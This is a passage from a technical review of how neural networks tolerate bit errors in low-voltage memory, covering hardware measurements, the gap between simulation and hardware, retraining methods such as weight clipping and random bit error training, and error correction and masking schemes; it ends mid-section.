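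Yang and Murmann describe their work as the first study of bit errors in convolutional networks with measurements on real silicon. Their measurements used an 8 KB SRAM, which holds about 8,000 weights at 8 bits each, a tiny part of a modern network. The result is therefore better evidence of this SRAM's voltage and power than of how a complete accelerator would behave.

### Weights in FPGA memory

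On older FPGA boards, the on-chip memory (block RAM) has its own power supply. Researchers can therefore lower its voltage while keeping the arithmetic circuits at the rated level, so any loss of accuracy must come from the memory.

In *Experimental Study of Aggressive Undervolting in FPGAs*, Salami, Unsal and Cristal Kestelman used this approach on the VC707, a 28-nanometre board rated at 1 volt. Their network classifies MNIST digits and has about 1.5 million weights, all stored in block RAM. The images stayed in ordinary off-chip memory. At 0.61 volts and above, the network got 2.56% of the images wrong. Below that, the error grew exponentially, reaching 6.15% at 0.54 volts, the lowest voltage at which the board worked.

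This took very few wrong bits. In a later study, *Power and Accuracy of Multi-Layer Perceptrons (MLPs) under Reduced-voltage FPGA BRAMs Operation* (2020), the same team measured 334.7 faults per megabit at 0.54 volts on this board, a BER of about 0.03% (3 × 10⁻⁴), and an accuracy loss of 3.46 percentage points. The MNIST classifier that Stutz and colleagues simulated lost only 0.3 points at a BER of 1%, so a simulation of one MNIST network is a poor guide to another. Several differences could explain the gap, since the FPGA network is fully connected, stores its weights in 16 bits and had faults concentrated in a few memory blocks.

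The earlier study reported a higher fault rate, 653 per megabit, for the same board at the same voltage. Nearly all faults on these boards turn a 1 into a 0, and a network's weights contain many zeros. This probably explains why about half as many errors occurred with the network in memory.

The 2020 study covered four boards. On average, the first faults appeared 405 millivolts below the rated voltage, and accuracy stayed the same for another 20 millivolts, down to 0.575 volts. At that voltage the memory had 1.4 faults per megabit, a bit error rate of about 0.0001% (10⁻⁶). In a network with 1.5 million 16-bit weights, that is about 30 wrong bits. Reagen and colleagues found similar limits in simulation, where 16-bit networks tolerated 9 to 58 flipped bits without losing accuracy.

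Below 0.575 volts the boards differed widely. The VC707 lost 3.46 points of accuracy at its lowest working voltage, while one of the two KC705 boards, with 36.9 faults per megabit, lost 0.28 points. The loss seems to increase with the number of faults, but the KC705 probably ran a smaller or less precise version of the network, because its 890 memory blocks of 16 kilobits cannot hold 1.5 million 16-bit weights.

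According to the project's slides (Arslan 2020, *FPGAVolt*), the weights of the last layer were 5.7 times as vulnerable as those of the first. The network used the sigmoid function, which limits the damage from a badly wrong weight better than ReLU does.

The slides also break down the power of the VC707 while it ran the network. The table leaves out the small differences between runs.

| Block RAM voltage | Block RAM power | Rest of the chip | Total |
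|---|---|---|---|
| 1 V (rated) | 2.39 W | 6.47 W | 8.86 W |
| 0.61 V (no errors) | 0.25 W | 6.47 W | 6.72 W |
| 0.54 V (lowest working voltage) | 0.15 W | 6.47 W | 6.62 W |

Removing the guardband cut total power by 24%. Lowering the voltage further, to 0.54 volts, saved another 40% of the block RAM's power, but this was only 1.5% of the chip's total, and the classification error more than doubled. As on the MATIC chip, nearly all of the saving came before the first bit failed.

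### Larger networks on FPGAs, but not on failing memory

In *An Experimental Study of Reduced-Voltage Operation in Modern FPGAs*, Salami and a larger team later ran five image classifiers, including AlexNet and ResNet50, on three newer boards called ZCU102. Block RAM used less than 0.1% of the 12.59 watts of on-chip power on these 16-nanometre chips, so the team instead lowered the supply that feeds the arithmetic units, logic, buffers and wiring. The errors in this study do not come from undervolted block RAM, and the weights stayed in off-chip memory at its normal voltage.

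At about 0.54 volts, only 0.03 volts below V_min, the classifiers did no better than chance. Most of the errors came from circuits that were too slow for the clock. At 250 MHz instead of 333 MHz, the networks lost no accuracy at 0.545 to 0.56 volts. A slower clock would not fix SRAM cells that flip when read, as the MATIC cells did.

Where the manufacturer of these boards has already cut block RAM power to a fraction of a percent, lowering the block RAM voltage further saves almost no power.

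### How closely simulations match hardware

Researchers need accuracy figures from real memory errors to check a simulation. Reagen and colleagues had such figures for one small MNIST network with its weights in undervolted SRAM.

Koppula and colleagues made the same check for DRAM. They ran LeNet on modules from three major manufacturers at reduced voltage and with a shortened activation wait, and compared its accuracy with that in a simulation using Error Model 0, the error model that best fitted all three modules. They judged the real and simulated accuracies to be very similar, but they show the comparison only in a graph, without a number for the difference.

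They had fitted the model to errors from real modules, so the test shows that two parameters are enough to reproduce how a profiled module affects LeNet, but not that the model can predict the effect of an unprofiled module. The test also doesn't cover memories with strong clusters of errors, like those Chang and colleagues found in some DRAM modules, because the model with evenly spread errors happened to suit all three.

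Yüksel and colleagues set a harder test for SRAM. They took fault maps measured on FPGA boards, placed the weights of two small classifiers on them, and calculated the resulting accuracy. This is a replay of real faults and not a run on the board, but the positions of the faults are real. They then repeated the calculation with two kinds of artificial maps:

- Random maps had the measured number of faults and of faulty memory blocks, but scattered the faults within those blocks.
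- Patterned maps also copied how faults are arranged inside a block, such as the number of faults in each row and the distance between them.

The team took the patterns from 2,000 memory blocks and tested the artificial maps on 950 others. Accuracy with the patterned maps differed from accuracy with real faults by 3.6% on average, while the random maps were off by as much as 23.2%.

The arrangement of faults within a row may partly explain this. Each row has 16 cells, and two faults in the same row were most often eight columns apart. If the row holds two 8-bit weights, faults eight columns apart affect the same bit position in both. When that position is the highest bit, both weights change by the largest possible amount. Randomly scattered faults rarely form such a pair.

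The number format also mattered. At the lowest voltage, LeNet-5, a small digit classifier, had an accuracy of 14% with 8-bit weights and 60% with 4-bit weights. When Stutz and colleagues simulated random errors, 4-bit weights did worse than 8-bit ones. But they gave each layer its own range, while Yüksel and colleagues used a 4-bit format with a quarter of the range of their 8-bit format, which limits the damage from each flip.

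An accuracy of 14% is also far worse than the 93.86% that the larger MNIST network kept when it ran on the actual VC707. A small network fills only a few memory blocks, and in these FPGAs a few blocks contain most of the faults, so its accuracy may depend heavily on which blocks the designer uses. A network that fills most of the memory uses a more typical mix of good and bad blocks.

When Stutz and colleagues replayed real SRAM errors, the uniform model also failed for the two chips whose errors lined up in columns. Simulating a chip therefore requires the locations of its faults as well as its BER, at least when faults are common.

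### Hardware tests from 2026

Most recent work on undervolted hardware has tested arithmetic circuits or has not lowered the voltage enough to make memory fail. *VolTune* (2026), a design for changing an FPGA's voltage while the chip is running, still cites the studies by Salami and colleagues as the experimental evidence on how FPGAs behave at low voltage.

*VeSGA* (2026) comes close to directly comparing simulation with hardware. It describes an FPGA design that classifies graphs with hyperdimensional computing, a method that represents data as very long strings of bits and does not use a neural network. In simulation, flipping up to 0.1% of the bits changed accuracy by at most 0.4 percentage points, and flipping 10% changed it by at most 1.4 points. The researchers then lowered the supply voltage of the FPGA's logic from 0.85 to 0.65 volts, the lowest setting its regulator allowed. The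 results for all 7,538 graphs were identical to those at the rated voltage, and the dynamic energy per graph fell by half.

The hardware test could not confirm the simulated tolerance, because lowering the voltage produced no errors until the team also raised the clock speed. At 230 MHz, one processing unit corrupted most of its results, but accuracy on five of the data sets stayed within the normal variation between test runs. Those errors came from circuits that were too slow, so they provide little evidence of how wrong bits in memory affect accuracy.

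*Faults That Fortify* (2026) tested arithmetic on a graphics processor, multiplying two sets of 32-bit floating-point (FP32) numbers a billion times at the processor's lowest stable voltage and comparing every bit with the results at the rated voltage. Nearly all the flips were in the fraction bits, with far fewer in the exponent, and a trained image classifier lost almost no accuracy. Simulations of memory errors usually make every bit equally likely to flip, including the highest exponent bit, so this result is no reason to expect FP32 weights to survive in undervolted memory.

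For transformers, researchers still combine error rates from one source with accuracy from another. Gao and colleagues took their highest BER, 10%, from earlier measurements of SRAM and DRAM and flipped weight bits in software. One of the SRAM studies they cite found that lowering the voltage to 76% of V_min cut the energy per access by 56% and raised the BER above 10%. Gao and colleagues' simulated binary transformers had begun to lose accuracy by a BER of 10%, but the group did not run them on such a memory.

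The FPGA network that Salami and colleagues tested has about 1.5 million weights, more than LeNet or any of the MATIC networks. An 8-billion-parameter language model has over 5,000 times as many. At a BER of 0.0001% (10⁻⁶), which did no harm to the FPGA network, the language model would contain about 128,000 wrong bits if its weights were stored in 16 bits each.

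## Experiments that retrain networks with bit errors

A network can lose accuracy on faulty memory because the errors destroy information that any set of weights would need, or because ordinary training produced weights that are sensitive to bit errors. Retraining the same network with bit errors present helps distinguish these causes. If accuracy recovers, the original weights contributed to the loss.

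Training repeats a few steps many times. In the forward pass, the network classifies a batch of examples, and a loss function measures how wrong the answers are. In the backward pass, the program calculates the gradient, which is how much a small change in each weight would change the loss. It then moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The methods below put bit errors into the weights for the forward pass but update an error-free copy.

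### Training around known faults

Kim and colleagues retrain a network for one particular chip. Their method, MATIC, has four steps:

1. A computer profiles the weight memory at the target voltage and maps every failing cell.
2. It turns this map into two masks for each weight. The OR mask has a 1 wherever a cell always reads 1, and the AND mask has a 0 wherever a cell always reads 0.
3. Before each forward pass, the training program rounds the weights to the chip's number format and applies both masks. The result is the set of values that the chip would actually read.
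4. The program calculates the loss and the gradient with these values and updates the weights.

Suppose a weight has the integer value 38, or 00100110. If the cell worth 16 always reads 1 and the cell worth 4 always reads 0, the masks turn the weight into 00110010, or 50. This memory location can't hold 38, and each stuck bit halves the number of values it can hold. The gradient reflects the wrong value's effect on the network's output, so training adjusts the other weights to make up for it.

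The update rule is

new w = m − α × gradient + ε

where m is the weight after rounding and masking, α is the step size, and ε is the fraction that rounding removed. Most updates are much smaller than one quantization step. Without ε, rounding would erase them each time, and the weights would hardly move.

On the physical chip, weights adapted in this way recovered most of the lost accuracy.

### Raising the error rate in steps

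Koppula and colleagues found that retraining sometimes fails if it uses the full bit error rate (BER) from the start. In their test on ResNet101, retraining this way left the network less accurate than no retraining.

Curricular retraining starts with no errors and raises the bit error rate in steps to the target. Raising it every two epochs (passes through all the training examples) worked well. The forward pass uses approximate DRAM, or software that imitates it, and the backward pass uses reliable DRAM. The program also replaces impossibly large values with zero, because one flipped exponent bit can otherwise ruin training.

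Retraining for ten to fifteen epochs was enough to raise the tolerable BER by a factor of 5 to 10. For ResNet101 on CIFAR-10, this took less than ten minutes on one graphics processor. The researchers then searched for the new tolerable BER, chose DRAM settings to match, and repeated the cycle until the tolerable BER stopped rising.

The retrained networks were no more accurate than the originals on reliable DRAM. Koppula and colleagues conclude that retraining with bit errors fits the network to the errors of a particular memory, and that bit errors do not improve training in general as some kinds of random noise do.

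### Training on errors that change every time

The method of Stutz and colleagues, random bit error training, needs no measurements of a chip. For each batch of images, the program does the following:

1. It limits every weight to a fixed range, such as −0.1 to 0.1. This is weight clipping.
2. It converts the weights to integers and back, runs the network and calculates a first gradient.
3. It flips random bits in the integers at the chosen BER, converts them back, runs the network on the same images and calculates a second gradient.
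4. It combines the two gradients with equal weight and uses the result to update the floating-point weights, which contain no bit errors.

The quantity to minimize is therefore the sum of two losses:

L(network with clean weights) + L(network with bit errors)

The clean loss keeps the network accurate on error-free memory and makes training more stable. Because the flipped bits change with every batch, the weights cannot adapt to particular faulty cells.

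Here too, training with bit errors from the start can prevent the network from learning anything. On CIFAR-10, the program therefore injects errors only after the clean loss falls below 1.75. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class, so guessing among ten classes gives 2.30. Gradually increasing the BER, much as in curricular retraining, brought no further benefit. At a BER of 1%, the classification error was 7.98% at best with the gradual increase, compared with 7.60% without it.

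The second forward and backward pass doubles the computation, but training took about three times as long because the code that flipped the bits was slow. This training method does not slow down the finished network.

### Why a cap on the weights helps

Weight clipping reduces the damage from bit errors even when the network is trained without them. Stutz and colleagues attribute the benefit to how clipping interacts with the loss function. Smaller weights alone do not explain it, because scaling down a whole network does not affect its robustness.

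The loss is low only if the network gives the correct class a probability close to 1, which requires that class's score to be far above the others. A few large weights can produce this gap, but if weight size is capped, many weights have to contribute.

Suppose a neuron has 100 inputs, all equal to 1, and must produce a weighted sum of 1. Without a cap on weight size, it could have one weight of 1 and 99 weights of zero. The quantization range then extends to 1, so a flipped sign bit in any of the 100 weights changes the sum by about 1. With a cap of 0.1, the neuron needs at least ten nonzero weights, but the range extends only to 0.1, so a flipped sign bit changes the sum by about 0.1.

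The researchers tested this explanation with label smoothing, which trains the network to assign a probability of 0.9 instead of 1 to the correct class and divide the remaining 0.1 among the other nine classes. Because this requires a smaller gap between scores, the network should rely on fewer weights and tolerate fewer errors. The table shows the robust error on CIFAR-10 at a BER of 1%.

| Cap on the weights | Clean error | Robust error | Robust error with label smoothing |
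|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.32% | 32.05% | Not reported |
| 0.15 | 4.42% | 13.08% | 29.40% |
| 0.1 | 4.82% | 8.93% | 10.59% |
| 0.05 | 5.44% | 7.18% | 7.30% |
| 0.025 | 7.10% | 8.18% | Not reported |

Label smoothing removed most of the benefit with a cap of 0.15, as the explanation predicts, but made almost no difference with a cap of 0.05. A very tight cap may force the network to use many weights even when it is trained for lower confidence. Networks with a cap also had fewer weights at zero and more that were large relative to the maximum, which supports the explanation.

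The cap has a cost. At 0.025, the network could no longer reach high confidence, and its clean error rose to 7.10%.

### How much of the loss training removes

Layers differ widely in the size of their weights, so a single cap restricts some layers much more than others. In a later version of the work, Stutz and colleagues gave each layer its own cap, proportional to the range of that layer's weights in a network trained without a cap. The next table compares the methods for 8-bit weights on CIFAR-10. The bit errors injected during training had a BER of 1%.

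| Training | Clean error | Robust error at 0.5% | Robust error at 1% | Robust error at 1.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.32% | 11.28% | 32.05% | 68.65% |
| One cap of 0.1 | 4.82% | 6.95% | 8.93% | 12.22% |
| One cap of 0.1, with random bit errors | 4.90% | 6.36% | 7.41% | 8.65% |
| A cap per layer | 4.96% | 6.21% | 7.04% | 8.14% |
| A cap per layer, with random bit errors | 4.62% | 5.62% | 6.36% | 7.02% |

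At a BER of 1%, bit errors raise the ordinary network's error by 27.7 percentage points. The best retrained network's error at that rate is 2.0 points above the ordinary network's clean error. Retraining therefore avoids more than 90% of the increase without changing the network design or the number of wrong bits.

Most of the improvement comes from the weight cap, and training with random bit errors helped much less without it. With a very loose cap of 1, the robust error was 14.90% at a BER of 1%, and the clean error rose to 7.38%. Training with bit errors alone tends to produce a few larger weights, which widens the quantization range and makes every flip more harmful.

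The best network in the table exceeds its clean error by one percentage point, the common margin, at a BER of about 0.5%. The ordinary network does so between 0.05% and 0.1%. The best network therefore tolerates a BER 5 to 10 times higher, the same gain that Koppula and colleagues report for curricular retraining. Stutz and colleagues estimate that this gain allows an energy saving of about 20% per SRAM access compared with the minimum safe voltage.

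Training also narrows the differences in accuracy between chips. At a BER of 1%, the standard deviation of accuracy over 50 simulated chips was 6.00 percentage points for the ordinary network, 0.46 for the one trained with a cap of 0.1, and 0.29 for the one trained with both the cap and random bit errors. A manufacturer could therefore expect similar accuracy from chips with the same BER, at least if their errors are evenly scattered.

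The protection does not extend far beyond the BER used in training. With a cap of 0.1, the network trained at a BER of 1% had a robust error of 27.21% at a BER of 2.5%, no better than the network with only the cap, which had 27.02%. Training at a BER of 2% lowered the robust error to 10.91% but raised the clean error from 4.90% to 5.71%.

Results on other tasks vary:

- ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, at a BER of 1.5%, had a robust error of 90.98% after ordinary training, 36.39% with a cap, and 11.27% with a cap and random bit errors.
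- A digit classifier for MNIST with only 2 bits per weight had an error of 0.9% at a BER of 12.5%. With a cap alone, it did no better than guessing.
- On CIFAR-100, a BER of 0.1% still raised the error by more than three percentage points, even with both methods.
- On TinyImageNet, a harder set of photographs, random bit errors in training added less to the benefit of the cap.

The share of the loss that training can remove seems to shrink as the task gets harder.

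### One fixed pattern is not enough

MATIC trains a network for one map of faults. Stutz and colleagues tested whether such a network also works with other errors. They trained a network with a cap of 0.15 on a single pattern with a BER of 2.5%, then tested it on the same pattern and on new random ones. In their patterns, the errors at a BER of 1% are a subset of those at 2.5%, as on a chip whose voltage rises slightly.

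| Training | Errors in the test | Robust error at 1% | Robust error at 2.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed pattern at 2.5% | Same pattern | 8.50% | 7.41% |
| Fixed pattern at 2.5% | Random patterns | 12.09% | 61.59% |
| Cap only | Random patterns | 13.08% | 61.20% |

On the bit-error pattern it was trained with, the network did worse when fewer bits were wrong. The difference was larger without a cap, where the network's error was 7.87% at a BER of 2.5% and 14.14% at 1%. This is probably because the weights compensate for particular wrong bits, and the compensation causes errors when those bits are correct.

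The network trained on a fixed pattern did about as well on random patterns as a network that had only the cap, so the training added little or no robustness to bit errors in general.

Real fault maps gave more extreme results. On one chip with errors along columns, a network trained for a BER of 0.63% without a cap had a robust error of 10.76%. At a higher voltage, where the BER was about 0.1%, its error rose to 85.84%. An ordinary network had an error of 6.00% on the same chip at a BER of 0.14%. Training with a cap of 0.15 reduced the error at the higher voltage from 85.84% to 12.02%.

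This is a serious practical problem because engineers normally expect a higher voltage to be safer. The MATIC chip partly avoids it because its voltage controller keeps roughly the same cells failing, but every chip still needs its own fault map and training run.

### Does the error model have to fit the memory?

Results from Koppula and colleagues seem to favour training for a particular memory. They retrained ResNet101 with two error models, one that closely matched the DRAM module and one that did not. Retraining with the close match let the network keep an accuracy of 89% at a BER more than ten times higher than before retraining, while the poor match brought little improvement.

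Stutz and colleagues found that training with evenly scattered errors also protected a network against real errors that were not evenly scattered. They tested the network on the three SRAM fault maps used for the ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, one with scattered errors and two with errors along columns. The table shows robust errors for a cap of 0.05, with and without random bit errors in training at a BER of 1.5%.

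| Chip and BER | Ordinary training | Cap only | Cap and random bit errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip 1, about 0.86% | 23.57% | 7.17% | 7.04% |
| Chip 1, about 2.7% | 89.84% | 10.50% | 9.37% |
| Chip 2, about 1% | 74.00% | 10.02% | 9.00% |
| Chip 3, about 0.5% | 80.49% | 11.88% | 12.44% |

Using a separate cap for each layer and training at a BER of 2% reduced the robust errors further, to 7.58% on the first chip at the higher BER and 7.34% on the second.

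These results conflict less than they appear to. Capping the weights, which does not depend on any error model, accounts for nearly all of the improvement on the real chips. Training with random bit errors helped a little on the first two chips and did slight harm on the third, which agrees with the finding that training on the wrong kind of error brings little benefit. Koppula and colleagues did not cap the weights, so their networks depended entirely on the errors used in training.

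The third chip also shows that generalization has limits. At a BER of 0.5%, the same network had a robust error of 12.44% on the chip, about twice the 6.50% it had with uniform errors. The evidence covers three SRAM chips and one network. Nobody seems to have tested a cap using DRAM modules with the strong error clusters that Chang and colleagues measured.

### Errors in inputs and activations

Training with bit errors in the weights does not protect a network against bit errors in its other data. Stutz and colleagues trained networks with bit errors in different kinds of data, using a cap for each layer in every case. The table shows the classification error on CIFAR-10 when only one kind of data contains bit errors.

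| Errors during training | No errors in the test | Weights at 1% | Input images at 0.5% | Activations at 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.96% | 7.04% | 22.80% | 21.58% |
| Weights at 1% | 4.62% | 6.36% | 22.40% | 19.83% |
| Activations at 0.5% | 5.43% | 7.96% | 21.90% | 10.16% |
| Weights at 1%, inputs and activations at 0.1% | 9.16% | 11.09% | 13.80% | 13.51% |

Training with the right kind of bit error halved the damage from activation errors, and it reduced the damage from errors in the input images even more. A network trained with errors in 1% of weight bits and 0.1% of input bits had an error rate of 9.10% when 0.5% of the input bits were wrong, compared with 22.40% when training left out the input errors.

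Training for all three kinds at once nearly doubled the error on memory without bit errors, from 4.62% to 9.16%. Part of the accuracy loss may therefore be unavoidable for this network if a chip keeps all its data at the same low voltage. A larger network or a better training method might still reduce it.

### Tolerable error rates and energy savings after retraining

Koppula and colleagues report the most complete set of tolerable BERs. They retrained eight networks with errors in both weights and feature maps, again with a margin of 1%. YOLO and YOLO-Tiny locate objects in photographs, and the other six are classifiers.

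| Network | Tolerable BER, 32-bit floating point | Tolerable BER, 8-bit integers | Voltage reduction, 8-bit integers |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 5% | 5% | 0.35 V |
| YOLO | 5% | 4% | 0.30 V |
| ResNet101 | 4% | 4% | 0.30 V |
| YOLO-Tiny | 3.5% | 3% | 0.30 V |
| AlexNet | 3% | 3% | 0.30 V |
| DenseNet201 | 1.5% | 1.5% | 0.25 V |
| MobileNetV2 | 1% | 0.5% | 0.10 V |
| SqueezeNet1.1 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.10 V |

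The two compact networks, MobileNetV2 and SqueezeNet1.1, tolerate the fewest errors. The floating-point networks do as well as the 8-bit ones only because the system replaces impossible values with zero.

The 4% BER that Koppula and colleagues report as tolerable for ResNet101 on CIFAR-10 is about eight times the best result of Stutz and colleagues on the same dataset. Koppula and colleagues have an easier task because they test each network on the kind of error used in its training. This cannot explain the whole gap, because even the fixed-pattern network of Stutz and colleagues lost about three percentage points of accuracy at a BER of 2.5% on its own pattern. The networks and quantization methods also differ.

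In simulation, an ordinary processor saved 21% of DRAM energy on average, and 29% when running YOLO and VGG. A graphics processor saved 37%, and two neural-network accelerators saved 31 to 32%. With the low-power DRAM used in phones, the accelerators saved 21%. When no accuracy loss was allowed, the ordinary processor's average saving fell to 16%.

The energy saving for a whole system is smaller, because DRAM uses only part of the system's energy. Koppula and colleagues estimate that one of the accelerators would use 26.8% less energy in fully connected layers but only 7% less in convolutional layers, which reuse each number many times.

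Reducing DRAM latency made the CPU 8% faster on average and the GPU 2.7% faster. It did not speed up the accelerators, which can predict what data they need and fetch it in advance.

These figures also depend on how well the voltage cuts carry over between types of memory. The cuts in the table start from 1.35 volts, but the simulated systems mostly use DDR4, which is rated at 1.2 volts.

Allowing a one-percentage-point drop in accuracy can also make the energy savings look better than they are, because a smaller network on reliable memory might save as much energy for the same loss. Boukli Hacene, Leduc-Primeau and colleagues tested this in *Training Modern Deep Neural Networks for Memory-Fault Robustness* (2019) with PreActResNet18, a CIFAR-10 classifier that is 94.87% accurate. A version with about half the weights reached 94.41%, and one with about a quarter reached 93.45%.

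They therefore compared faulty and reliable memory at equal accuracy. Their energy model assumes that the probability p of a faulty cell rises exponentially as the memory's energy use falls:

p = e^(−12.8η)

Here η is the energy used as a fraction of what reliable memory uses. The fault probability is 0.1% at η = 0.54 and 1% at η = 0.36.

Retraining in this study sets random weights and activations to zero, which imitates a chip that detects faulty bits and pulls the affected values towards zero. At equal accuracy, faulty memory used 1.5 times less energy than reliable memory with ordinary training and 2.3 times less with retraining. The share of zeroed values had to be twice the fault probability, and an equal share brought no improvement. The savings are smaller than the fall in η alone suggests, because the comparison is with a smaller reliable network. The energy model covers only memory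 accesses, not fault detection.

### Studies from 2025 and 2026, and language models

Recent work has continued both approaches, training for known faults and training for errors in general. *Regularization-based Framework for Quantization-, Fault- and Variability-Aware Training* (2025) trains for known faults. It replaces each weight with the nearest value that its faulty cells can hold and adds a term to the loss function that accounts for the faults. On CIFAR-10, a 4-bit VGG-13 trained this way tolerated a stuck-cell rate of 20%, and a 3-bit version tolerated 30%. On ImageNet, a 4-bit ResNet-18 tolerated 20%.

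These rates count stuck cells, which cause errors only when the stored bit differs from the stuck value, so 20% corresponds to a BER of roughly 10% if the stored bits are half 0s and half 1s. The method also requires the locations of the stuck cells, so it probably has the same difficulty with new chips and voltages as other methods that train on a fixed error map.

Training cannot easily protect the few numbers that affect a whole layer. *Mitigating multiple single-event upsets during deep neural network inference using fault-aware training* (2025) simulated the bit flips that radiation causes. Training with these faults made the networks more tolerant of them without reducing accuracy on fault-free hardware. But flips in the parts of the network that use 32-bit numbers caused errors so large that the quantization scale became unstable during training, so the researchers had to assume that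 hardware protects those parts.

Yayla and Kumar argue that training with bit flips is unlikely to be a lasting solution, partly because a high BER during training can reduce accuracy. The results of Stutz and colleagues show such a reduction, though it is small when the weights are capped. Yayla and Kumar instead build a margin into the loss function, so that training aims for a certain distance between the network's scores. The label-smoothing test also suggests that this distance matters, since robustness fell when the network no longer needed a large distance between scores. *LEAN* (2026) also uses the loss function, but to change how sensitive the network is to errors in its weights.

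There seems to be no published experiment that retrains a large language model with random bit errors in its stored weights. *ReaLM* (2025), a study of calculation errors in language models, describes fine-tuning with faults as prohibitively expensive and poor at scaling to large models.

Two obstacles may make this training hard to apply to large language models. It adds a second forward and backward pass for every batch, which is practical for a classifier with 5.5 million weights but would double the already enormous computation needed to train a model with billions. The methods of Stutz and colleagues also assume fixed-point weights, where a cap limits the damage from any flip. Language models often use 16-bit floating point, where one flipped exponent bit can push a weight past any cap.

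The very low tolerable BERs measured for language models come from models trained without bit errors. In image classifiers trained that way, most of the loss turned out to be avoidable, so it is still unknown how much of the loss measured in language models is inherent.

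## Experiments that correct or mask only some errors

Some experiments remove some of the errors instead of retraining the network to tolerate them. They either restore the correct bits or replace a bad value with a harmless one. If removing one kind of error restores accuracy, that kind was causing the drop.

### Error-correcting codes

An error-correcting code adds check bits, which the memory controller calculates from the data. The simplest check bit is a parity bit, which records whether a group of bits contains an even or an odd number of ones. One flipped bit changes the parity, so the controller can detect the error but not locate it. A correcting code uses several parity checks, each over a different selection of bits. The controller repeats the checks when it reads the data, and the combination of failed checks identifies the flipped bit.

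The most common code, single-error correction and double-error detection (SECDED), adds 8 check bits to every 64 data bits. It corrects one wrong bit per word and detects two. With three or more, it may miss the errors or flip a correct bit.

If every bit is wrong independently with probability p, the share of 64-bit words with two or more errors is

1 − (1 − p)^64 − 64p(1 − p)^63

The second term is the share of words without errors, and the third is the share with exactly one. At a bit error rate (BER) of 1%, 52.6% of words have no error, 34.0% have one, and 13.5% have two or more, as Stutz and colleagues also calculate. A hundred words contain 64 wrong bits on average, and SECDED repairs only 34 of them, which leaves a BER of almost 0.5%.

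The same code works well at lower error rates. At a BER of 0.1%, only 0.19% of words have two or more errors, and correction reduces the BER to about 0.006% (6 × 10⁻⁵). A code that repairs two bits per word would help at 1%, but 2.7% of words would still have too many errors for it to repair. Mubarik and colleagues found that the circuits for such a code take up about four times the area of those for SECDED.

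These calculations assume independent errors, which is too optimistic for undervolted DRAM. Chang and colleagues found more than two wrong bits in most faulty 64-bit units. Chipkill, a stronger code used in servers, can repair many wrong bits if they all come from one chip, but not errors in several chips. Chang and colleagues consider waiting longer during memory accesses a better remedy because it prevents the errors.

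### Masking faulty bits in SRAM

A chip that can tell which bits are faulty does not need to restore them. In *Minerva* (2016), a method for designing low-power accelerators, Reagen, Whatmough and colleagues compared three ways of treating faulty weight bits. They used a small fully connected network with 334,000 8-bit weights, which classified MNIST digits with 1.4% error.

Their design detects faults with Razor, a circuit that samples the output of each memory column twice and flags the column if the signal arrived late. Razor can flag any number of faults and shows which bits they affect. It adds 12.8% to the power of the weight memory and 0.3% to its area. A parity bit for each weight would add about 9% to the power and 11% to the area, but it would miss any even number of errors and could not show which bits were wrong when it did detect a fault.

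The team flipped weight bits in software and repeated each test 500 times. They allowed the classification error to rise by at most 0.14 percentage points, which is how much it normally varied between training runs.

| Treatment of faulty bits | Highest tolerable fault rate |
|---|---|
| None | Below 0.01% (10⁻⁴) |
| Word masking: set the whole weight to zero | About 0.1% |
| Bit masking: replace each faulty bit with the weight's sign bit | 4.4% |

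Bit masking works because of how two's complement stores small numbers. The integer 38 is 00100110, with zeros in its unused high places, and −38 is 11011010, with ones there. Copying the sign bit into the 64s place therefore leaves both numbers unchanged. Copying it into the 32s place turns 38 into 6 and −38 into −6. As long as the sign bit is correct, masking either leaves a weight unchanged or moves it towards zero.

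With protection, the network loses no measurable accuracy at a fault rate of 4.4%, even though about 30% of its 8-bit weights contain at least one faulty bit. Without protection, it performs no better than chance at fault rates above 0.1%. Most of the loss must therefore come from flips that make weights much larger or reverse their sign, and much less from the information that the faulty cells fail to store.

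The 4.4% figure depends on Razor detecting the faults. Razor detects late signals, so it suits cells that are too slow to read. It would probably miss cells like those on the MATIC chip, which flip during a read and then return the wrong value on time. The Zaragoza designs for activation memories avoid this problem by mapping the faulty cells in advance.

### Replacing impossible values

Some errors are obvious from the value alone. Most weights in SqueezeNet1.1 lie between −5 and 5, so a weight of 10⁸ must be wrong. Koppula and colleagues record the normal range of a network's values while training it on reliable memory. When the network later loads a value outside this range, the system replaces it with zero.

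In eight networks with 32-bit floating-point (FP32) numbers, this raised the tolerable BER from 0.00001% (10⁻⁷) to 0.1%, with less than 1% loss of accuracy. Nearly all the damage at BERs below 0.1% therefore came from values outside the normal range. At a BER of 0.1%, about 3% of FP32 numbers contain a flipped bit, but only about 0.1% have a flip in the highest exponent bit, which is the usual cause of enormous values.

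Koppula and colleagues also tried clamping, which replaces an out-of-range value with the nearest limit of the normal range. Clamping gave lower accuracy than zeroing in every network, for example by 8% on CIFAR-10 and 7% on ImageNet, probably because most weights are small. If the true weight was 0.01, zero is close to it, whereas a limit of 5 is 500 times too large.

Zeroing compensates for a weakness of floating point, so it should help less in other formats. Fixed-point numbers, for example, cannot leave their range, so a check for impossible values would detect few errors. With zeroing, the FP32 networks tolerated about the same BER as the ordinary 8-bit CIFAR-10 classifier of Stutz and colleagues did without protection.

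RangeGuard, the 2026 design by Ko and colleagues, refines this idea for language models. It divides all possible values into a few ranges and gives each range a short label. The controller calculates check bits from the labels instead of the data, and stores them in the 16 bits that graphics processors already set aside for check bits per 256 bits of data. When data is read, the controller recomputes the labels, uses the check bits to find any that have changed, and replaces each bad value with a standard value from its original range. In one example, a value that was below 2 before the error is replaced with 0.5. RangeGuard does not correct errors that leave a value within its range.

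Ko and colleagues tested this with clustered faults based on a study of DDR5 memory failures. About 79% of the wrong bits came from faults that affect 32 neighbouring bits.

| Model | BER where accuracy drops without protection | Highest BER with nearly normal accuracy under RangeGuard |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁷ |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻⁷ |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻⁶ |

For the language models, the tolerable error rate rises by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 but is still far below the error rates of most undervolted memories. The same test included Weight Nulling, an older method that sets a weight to zero when its parity bit does not match. It missed half of the faults that spread over 16 bits, because these often flip an even number of bits, so accuracy was hardly better than without protection.

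### Leaving the low bits uncorrected

Mubarik and colleagues at AMD turned their measurements of sensitivity by bit position into a design for on-chip memory. For BF16 numbers, it works as follows:

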